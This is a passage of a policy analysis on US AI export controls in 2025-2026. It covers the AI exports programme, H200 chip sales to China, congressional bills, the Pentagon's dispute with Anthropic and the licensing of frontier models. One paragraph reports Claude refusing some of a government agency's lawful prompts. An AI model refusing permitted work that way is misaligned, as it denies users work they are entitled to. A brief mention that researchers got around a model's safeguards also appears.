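None of these conditions stops a customer from later running a Chinese model on the American servers. IFP warned that selling only hardware gives Chinese companies this opportunity, and urged the department to prefer cloud services run by American companies.

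### What the government provides

American diplomats show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of designated packages. The companies offering these packages may also get introductions to foreign officials, priority when they apply for related export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. A group of agencies called the Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinates the support, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of this help. A designated company can still fail to get a licence or a loan, and officials can support a competitor outside the programme.

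Federal financing is small compared with the companies' own spending. IFP calculates that the two main federal lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, can provide about $305 billion over six years across all types of projects. Spread evenly, that is about $51 billion a year, or 8% of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to invest in AI in 2026.

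AI will get only part of that money. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the White House wanted to use more than $100 billion of the Export-Import Bank's unused capacity for AI packages. But IFP notes that the bank's leaders had signalled plans to spend up to all of its remaining $100 billion on energy and critical minerals, so the two plans seem to rely largely on the same money.

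Help with licences may therefore be worth more to large companies than loans. A delay like the one Microsoft faced in the UAE can leave an expensive building idle. The government created the obstacle it is easing, but its help still gives companies a reason to bring their foreign plans to officials early.

### Pax Silica

The government has also tried to organise the countries that supply AI's raw materials and components. In December 2025 the State Department started Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea and several other partners to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and data centres. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. The group includes countries that the Diffusion Rule had placed in different tiers. Its members contribute different things, such as chipmaking equipment from Japan and energy and capital from the Gulf states. In June 2026 the United States announced new initiatives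 to expand the group (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

In August the State Department added a trade programme, the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project. The department proposes to spend up to $50 million on a system that would record where AI goods come from and certify trusted shipments, so customs officers could clear them faster. The first trial is in Panama, whose canal carries about 3% of the world's maritime trade, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). If the trial goes well, the department plans to extend the system to other members.

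The same records could help with enforcement, since a reliable shipment history would make it harder to pass off smuggled chips as legitimate. However, the announced purpose is speed, and at $50 million the project is tiny compared with the trade it is meant to serve. One large data centre can hold chips worth many times that amount.

### Does hosting American companies bind a partner?

The case for the deals depends on the host needing American companies more than they need the host. IFP gives the main reasons to think it does. An American company that runs the data centre can monitor its customers and cut them off. The host also buys a continuing service instead of a machine. To replace that service, a Chinese competitor would have to offer chips, cloud software and applications that worked well together.

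The host country also needs a steady supply of new chips to keep up, so the US government can maintain its influence by approving them in instalments. The Emirati agreement sets an annual quantity, and Qatar's chips are spread over about two years.

But the American companies commit themselves as well. They can stop serving an Emirati customer, but they can't move a data center or its power supply to the United States. If OpenAI or Microsoft came to depend on data centers in Abu Dhabi to serve customers elsewhere, a dispute with the UAE would hurt them too, and they would have good reason to lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. Reserving 80% of the UAE's chips for American companies makes it harder for the UAE or its customers to misuse them, but it also puts more American computing capacity in the country.

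How much this matters depends on how many chips the hosts receive. If the UAE received all the chips in the preliminary agreement, it could become important to the companies' worldwide capacity, but the quantities licensed for G42 and Humain by late 2025 were far too small for that. Most new AI compute was still going to the United States in 2026, so most of the companies' capacity was at home. For now the hosts probably need the Americans more than the Americans need them, though the balance would shift if China could export large numbers of good chips. Chavez warned that, for this reason, time might be running out to make such partnerships on American terms.

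Many possible partners will also try to avoid depending on the United States alone. IFP says countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to keep ties with both the United States and China. The more openly American officials describe exports as a way to keep countries dependent, the more those governments will want alternatives. IFP therefore suggested that officials stop talking about American "dominance" abroad, let foreign customers keep data in their own countries, and give them tools to test American models themselves. Those concessions could make a sale more likely, but data kept at home would also be easier to move to another supplier.

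### Data centres as targets

The Gulf's data centres are within range of Iranian drones and missiles. In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon. The damage interrupted cloud services in the region.

The sites were ordinary commercial data centres, not the new AI campuses. But a campus like Stargate UAE would be harder to protect in some ways, because it would put far more valuable equipment in one place. Cloud companies commonly spread a service across several nearby sites so it survives a fire or power cut at one of them. This helps less against an enemy that can attack several sites in a day.

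One advantage of the arrangement is that the UAE's interest in protecting the data centres gives it another reason to cooperate with American forces. But the arrangement also gives the United States more to defend, because if Washington treats foreign data centres as part of its lead in AI, an adversary can damage that lead without attacking American territory. The public may bear some of the financial losses from a conflict, because the Development Finance Corporation sells political risk insurance that covers them.

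The policy continued after the attacks, and eight months later the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 chips. The capacity in the Gulf may still be worth having if companies use it mainly for work they can move elsewhere in an emergency. Relying on it to train a frontier model or to provide services that the US military needs would be much riskier.

### Would the deals have happened anyway?

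The exports programme helps the United States only if it changes what foreign customers buy, and its critics doubt that it will. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, similarly argues that American companies already sell well abroad, so they may take the free help while the government claims their sales as political victories.

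The figures give this argument some support. According to IFP, American companies accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States by 2025, without any help from the programme. Salesforce says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. The company may well win new customers because of its designation, but its future contracts wouldn't show which customers it won for that reason.

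The programme's rules do little to prevent the problem. Applicants must name a target market, but it can be the whole world, and they don't need a buyer. The call for proposals treats an application as stronger if American support could dissuade a buyer from choosing a supplier from a country of concern, but it gives this factor no fixed weight and sets no limit on the number of packages. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a commentary on the call, predicts that companies will favour easy markets, and that officials and well-connected companies will push for the deals they prefer.

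Before the call came out, CNAS (2025) had recommended a stricter approach, in which public money would go only to strategically important exports that the market wouldn't deliver by itself, particularly in swing countries where companies might invest too little. In those countries, a loan guarantee or feasibility study might decide whether a project goes ahead. IFP named Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as priorities and advised against subsidising more growth in the Gulf or the European Union, where American companies were already strong.

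IFP supports its case with the record of the US Trade and Development Agency, which reports $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in 2024. That figure is a poor measure of the agency's effect because some of those exports would have happened anyway. IFP proposes better measures for the new programme: how soon data centres open, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their cloud contracts. Announced projects don't always lead to exports, and a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled. Even good results on IFP's measures would have to be compared with similar projects that received no help to show the programme's effect.

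A second phase of the programme, which opened for applications on 30 November 2026, may make that comparison easier. Companies don't have to offer all five layers and can now apply for help with a single deal with a foreign customer. Officials can therefore ask whether that customer has a Chinese offer and what the American company would do without support.

Brazil and Indonesia will be an early test, because BIS added licence requirements for them and three other countries in the same week that the Commerce Department announced the 33 packages. A Brazilian company now needs a US licence to buy its own chips, while a qualifying American cloud company can install the same chips in Brazil without one. This makes American cloud services easier to sell there, but it also shows Brazilians how dependent on the United States they would be if they bought them.

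## 2025 and 2026: selling AI chips to China

The Trump administration also bargained over chips for China, the main target of the export controls. It began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then agreed in August to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump said that if he was going to approve the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something", according to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). The deal had little effect at first, because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

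In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the government's share would rise to 25%. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its TPP is about 15,800, or 6.7 times the H20's.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence to send the H200 to China, but officials would now judge each application case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States already and fall below two limits:

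- a TPP of 21,000;
- a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

AMD's competing chip, the MI325X, falls just within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. The earlier tests did not limit memory bandwidth.

The exporter also had to certify that:

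- China and Macau together would receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers had;
- the sales wouldn't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- the buyer would screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples before the chips left the United States.

If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China. The cap would stop growing once Americans switched to newer chips. In effect, the government had returned to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

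### How many chips reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records. Companies had asked to send more than 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved about 879,000 of them, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were labeled "Approved, not shipped".

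Far fewer chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent took their first deliveries in August (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Sources told Reuters that by November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

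| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to send, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same period | about 879,000 |
| In Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling on H200 purchases, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large Chinese companies by November 2026 | about 10,000 |

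Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller stockpile than the 600,000 chips estimated by anonymous sources. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $23,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that would be about 100,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost nearly $14 billion. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in different quarters, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Mainland data centres are probably running tens of thousands of licensed H200s.

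In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips to train models, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Much of it was in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

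On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. US law still allowed the sales, but Nvidia may not have given them up entirely voluntarily. Beijing's restrictions had already made them difficult, and Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations that he had an affair with a Chinese spy. Also on 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national-security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

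### The denial theory

Opponents of the sales argue that each chip sold to China narrows the American lead in compute. Developers need compute to train better models and serve more customers, and American developers have far more of it than Chinese developers. If chip factories are already at full capacity, each sale may also leave an American customer with one chip fewer. At a House hearing in January 2026, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell it chips freely (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)).

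If this theory is right, Chinese developers should be short of compute without American chips, and the licensed sales should be large enough to help them noticeably. The quantities support the second prediction. Even if all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 879,000 H100s. At its late-2025 pace, Huawei would need 20 months to ship that much compute, and more than six years to match the 3.4 million chips that exporters wanted to send.

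The approved chips would equal only about 30% of what Nvidia shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, so they could make a big difference to Chinese developers without bringing China close to the American total. Their effect depends largely on whether they add to Chinese-made chips or replace them. As long as Chinese buyers want more chips than domestic factories can make, most imports should add to the country's compute.

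Prices suggest a real shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. However, Beijing was holding back hundreds of thousands of H200s at the time, so US restrictions were not the only cause of the shortage.

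In April 2026, just after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that export controls had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The agencies may have good evidence, but the public can't examine it. Mast was also sponsoring a bill to restrict the sales. Too few H200s have arrived in China for anyone to measure their effect on Chinese models.

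### The market-share theory

Huang argued that refusing to sell chips to China would help it more than selling them. Developers write software to suit the chips they use, and most use Nvidia's. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei gains income and users who help it find faults. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Kessler made a similar argument for the January rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

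If this theory is right, Chinese companies will buy American chips when it is legal, Chinese chipmakers will lose orders, and the income from the sales will pay for a useful amount of American research.

Besides the H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter. Nvidia might therefore be able to keep many Chinese developers on its software without selling them its best training chips. But the weaker cards could still provide a lot of computing power in total. If each had only the H20's TPP, 3 million of them would equal about 450,000 H100s.

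The theory was less accurate about what China's government would allow. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Beijing was willing to leave Chinese companies short of compute to protect demand for domestic chips. By August, James was reporting that domestic chips had taken over the market.

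Supporters of sales can reply that American controls made Chinese officials cautious. That is plausible, since those officials were already worried about dependence after the US cut off ZTE in 2018. But allowing H200 sales can't remove that caution, because the US had approved the H20, restricted it and approved it again within about two years, giving Chinese officials good reason to expect another reversal.

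Sales to China would also have added little money for research. Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, so $2.4 billion from China would have been about 4% of it. Nvidia could also often sell the same chips elsewhere, or use the factory capacity to make newer ones. Sales to China pay for extra research only if Chinese customers pay more than others would or buy chips that others don't want. Other customers may not want the H200 as it ages, so the argument that these sales fund research is stronger for old chips than for Blackwell.

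The evidence to late 2026 supports the denial theory more than the market-share theory. Chinese companies were short of advanced chips, and the licensed quantities were large compared with Chinese production. The market-share theory was right that those companies would want to buy American chips, but legal sales hadn't secured the market because Beijing could block the purchases. Lost US sales could still help Chinese chipmakers catch up over a decade, and one year of limited trade is too short to test that.

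### When the government takes a share of sales

The 25% payment doesn't help either theory much. It makes American chips more expensive or less profitable, which works against keeping the Chinese market. The Tax Policy Center made the same point about the earlier 15% deal. The payment also doesn't reduce the compute China gets from each chip.

Collecting the payment required an unusual route:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the H200.
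2. Nvidia brings the chip into the United States and pays a tariff of 25% of its value.
3. An American laboratory tests samples from the batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence.

Trump imposed the tariff in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the day before BIS's rule took effect. Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS still presumes it will deny licences for chips that reach China from any country other than the United States. Global Trade Alert notes that the same chips are exempt if they stay in an American data centre.

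The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identified three legal problems:

- The Export Control Reform Act's ban on licence fees, already an objection to the 15% deal, may apply here too. Officials can say that this is a separate tariff, but no court seems to have decided how far the ban reaches.
- The president used a law that lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. These chips enter the country only because the government requires them to, and almost immediately leave again.
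- The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government may charge exporters for a service, but a charge based on the value of the goods looks more like a tax.

Routing the chips through the United States may have solved one of these problems while making the constitutional one worse. Dong notes that Nvidia shipped the H20 from abroad, so the constitutional ban might not have covered the 15% payment. The H200 ships from the United States, which strengthens the objection. In the tariff's defence, the Congressional Research Service notes that chips made in the United States would be exempt, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude over tariffs.

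The courts may never settle the matter. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could lose its licences if it won. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue, argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers could show that the sales harmed them. By March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had mentioned only one related case, in which two Nvidia shareholders asked to see company records but didn't ask the court to stop the payments.

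Even a lawful payment would give the government a reason to approve risky sales. Selling another 100,000 H200s at $23,000 each would bring the government about $575 million, nearly three times the annual BIS budget that Gina Raimondo complained about in 2023. The money would go to the Treasury, so the officials who review applications wouldn't gain directly, but a president who has publicly asked for payment might press them to approve more.

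There is no direct evidence that revenue has changed a licensing decision, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to send. But 272,000 of the approved chips (31%) were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether BIS had seriously reviewed the security risks. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposed significant security requirements.

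The payment also makes it harder for the US to ask allies to give up sales to China. Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment could reasonably ask why American firms may now sell advanced chips there as long as the US government gets a quarter of the price.

### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025, the month of the H20 deal, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. The government received an option to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The stake has a clearer security purpose than a share of H200 sales, because Intel is the main American-owned company trying to make the most advanced processors in the United States.

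The government's shares in Intel create a broader conflict of interest than a charge on particular chips. China accounted for 29% of Intel's revenue in 2024, so stricter export controls could reduce the value of those shares. BIS also decides licences for Nvidia and AMD, which compete with Intel. Officials could secretly favour Intel, or competitors could wrongly suspect them of it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might legislate on whether officials should consider potential government revenue or shareholdings when making export-control decisions.

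### Companies on different sides

American companies have disagreed openly about sales to China. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before they exported advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly told Senate staff it did too. Nvidia said its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of chips. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it, which the White House backed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

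Each company had a commercial reason for its position. Cloud companies buy many chips, so priority over Chinese buyers would help them. They also rent computing power to Chinese customers outside China. Dong gives the example of ByteDance, which has run models on Amazon's cloud and trained them on Oracle's. If ByteDance could buy more chips, it might rent less computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, and Nvidia could lose one of its largest potential markets.

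These interests make it hard to treat "industry" as one partner of the government, though they don't make any of the companies wrong. By supporting a limit on Nvidia's exports, Microsoft helped one part of the government's policy and opposed what the White House wanted. The White House rejected the GAIN AI Act but accepted part of its idea a few weeks later, when BIS required exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders.

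### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's decision on the H200. The bill borrowed from the way Congress reviews arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before it allowed exports of chips at least as good as the H20 to adversaries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January by 42 to 2, with one member voting present (Roll Call, 2026).

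Sacks opposed the bill. He endorsed a social-media post which argued that it would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States favourably against China, ArcaMax reported. The power to approve or refuse chip sales gives a president something to offer in negotiations with Beijing, but the bill's supporters feared that Trump might give up a lasting advantage in AI for a temporary concession on trade. The post also attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One source said the campaign against the bill had improved its chances, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*.

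In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Of the two related bills, the Chip Security Act is meant to stop chips from being diverted, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. The three bills gained support after senators asked Huang, who had returned as chief executive in late November, hostile questions on 3 December about whether Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it the same day (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

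By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The AI OVERWATCH Act would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so that ban alone wouldn't stop BIS from licensing more H200s.

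## 2025 and 2026: disputes over military use, and licences on models

When Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018, the Defense Department found other contractors and left the company alone. But when Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, the department declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from department systems.

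The relationship had been close until then. In the summer of 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

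Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, had looser terms of use than the public version. The department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The contract set these limits, but Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

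### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which by then called itself the Department of War, began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The department wanted to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

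Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would protect Americans less than it seemed to. It objected to the use in weapons on the grounds that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

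The department mainly argued that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how to use their models. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It argued that if a supplier reserves control over some lawful uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

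Government lawyers also cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident shows that a model's training can interfere with lawful work even when the contract allows that work. That is a fair worry for a military customer, though it applies to any developer's models.

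The claim about a veto is weaker. Anthropic couldn't interrupt a military operation, and it had offered to leave. The department could have ended the contract and relied on the other three developers. Most of the legal dispute was about the steps the department took beyond ending the contract.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act implies that the military needs it.

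Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. At almost the same time, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on the military's classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

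Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It explained the difference between them in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

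| | District court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by 2 to 1 |

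In the first case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had not given it a chance to respond first, and had misused the purchasing law. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. Its main claim was that Anthropic kept hidden access to its models after delivery. By August, government lawyers had backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

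That left only "trust", which the department said it had lost partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and had told it that "we are very close here". The government was also still discussing how to use the company's newest model, Mythos. MeriTalk reported that Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another vendor lawfully.

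The appeals court gave the department much more latitude. The majority held that officials had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought it was the secretary's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology, and found that he had broken neither the law nor the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The war with Iran had already influenced the court in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI in wartime, MeriTalk reported.

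The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they apply different laws to different orders. The 2018 law's broader definition of who can pose a risk probably helped the government. Together the rulings seem to let a defence contractor use Claude for its ordinary business but not on a Pentagon contract. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that Anthropic was weighing its options after the September ruling (*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

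The September ruling matters for other suppliers too. The industry association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk, leaving contractors less certain whether their own conduct qualifies. If Claude is no riskier than competing models, the developer of any of those models could face the same treatment after a disagreement over contract terms.

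The military established that it wouldn't accept a supplier's limits on lawful uses, and it could turn to OpenAI and Google, which had also agreed to classified work. But during a war it lost Claude, which Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities". Other developers may now accept the military's terms more readily, or they may think harder before building a product for it that they can't safely withdraw.

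### Executive Order 14409

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials had become worried that Anthropic's next model could help hackers. The company announced the model, Mythos, in April 2026. A preview version had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic itself decided who could use the model, and at first limited access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

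On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a part in such decisions. J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, describes the process in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*:

1. The National Security Agency tests a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
2. If the model is capable enough, the agency designates it a "covered frontier model".
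3. The developer gives the government access 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Officials had planned 90 days and reportedly cut the period to win over sceptical companies. The whole process is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

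The order would give the government two of the advantages a state can gain from cooperative companies, if developers bring in their models early. Government experts would get to use a new model before rivals did, and they would learn what it could do in time to repair vulnerable systems. As Heath points out, the order didn't define a trusted partner or specify how long partners could have a model before everyone else.

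### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use, a week after the order. Three days later, on 12 June, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied to foreign persons both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Officials reportedly acted after another company warned them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

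This was an is-informed letter, the same instrument the government used in 2022 to stop Nvidia and AMD from sending their best chips to China. A chip company knows where its shipments go, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. The restriction on foreigners therefore also cut off American customers, including those using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

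On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore Mythos to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but the exemption didn't cover Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July.

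OpenAI had meanwhile prepared its next model, GPT-5.6, for a public launch on 26 June. It previewed the model for the government and, at the government's request, agreed to release it first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" for users. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. Within a month, the government had influenced the release of two leading developers' best models, using a legal order in the first case and a request in the second.

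### Why the legal theory was new

US export controls apply to technology as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a chip design to a colleague from China.

Someone who types a question into an AI service, though, receives only the answer, while the model stays on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export, as long as the companies didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had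 passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none.

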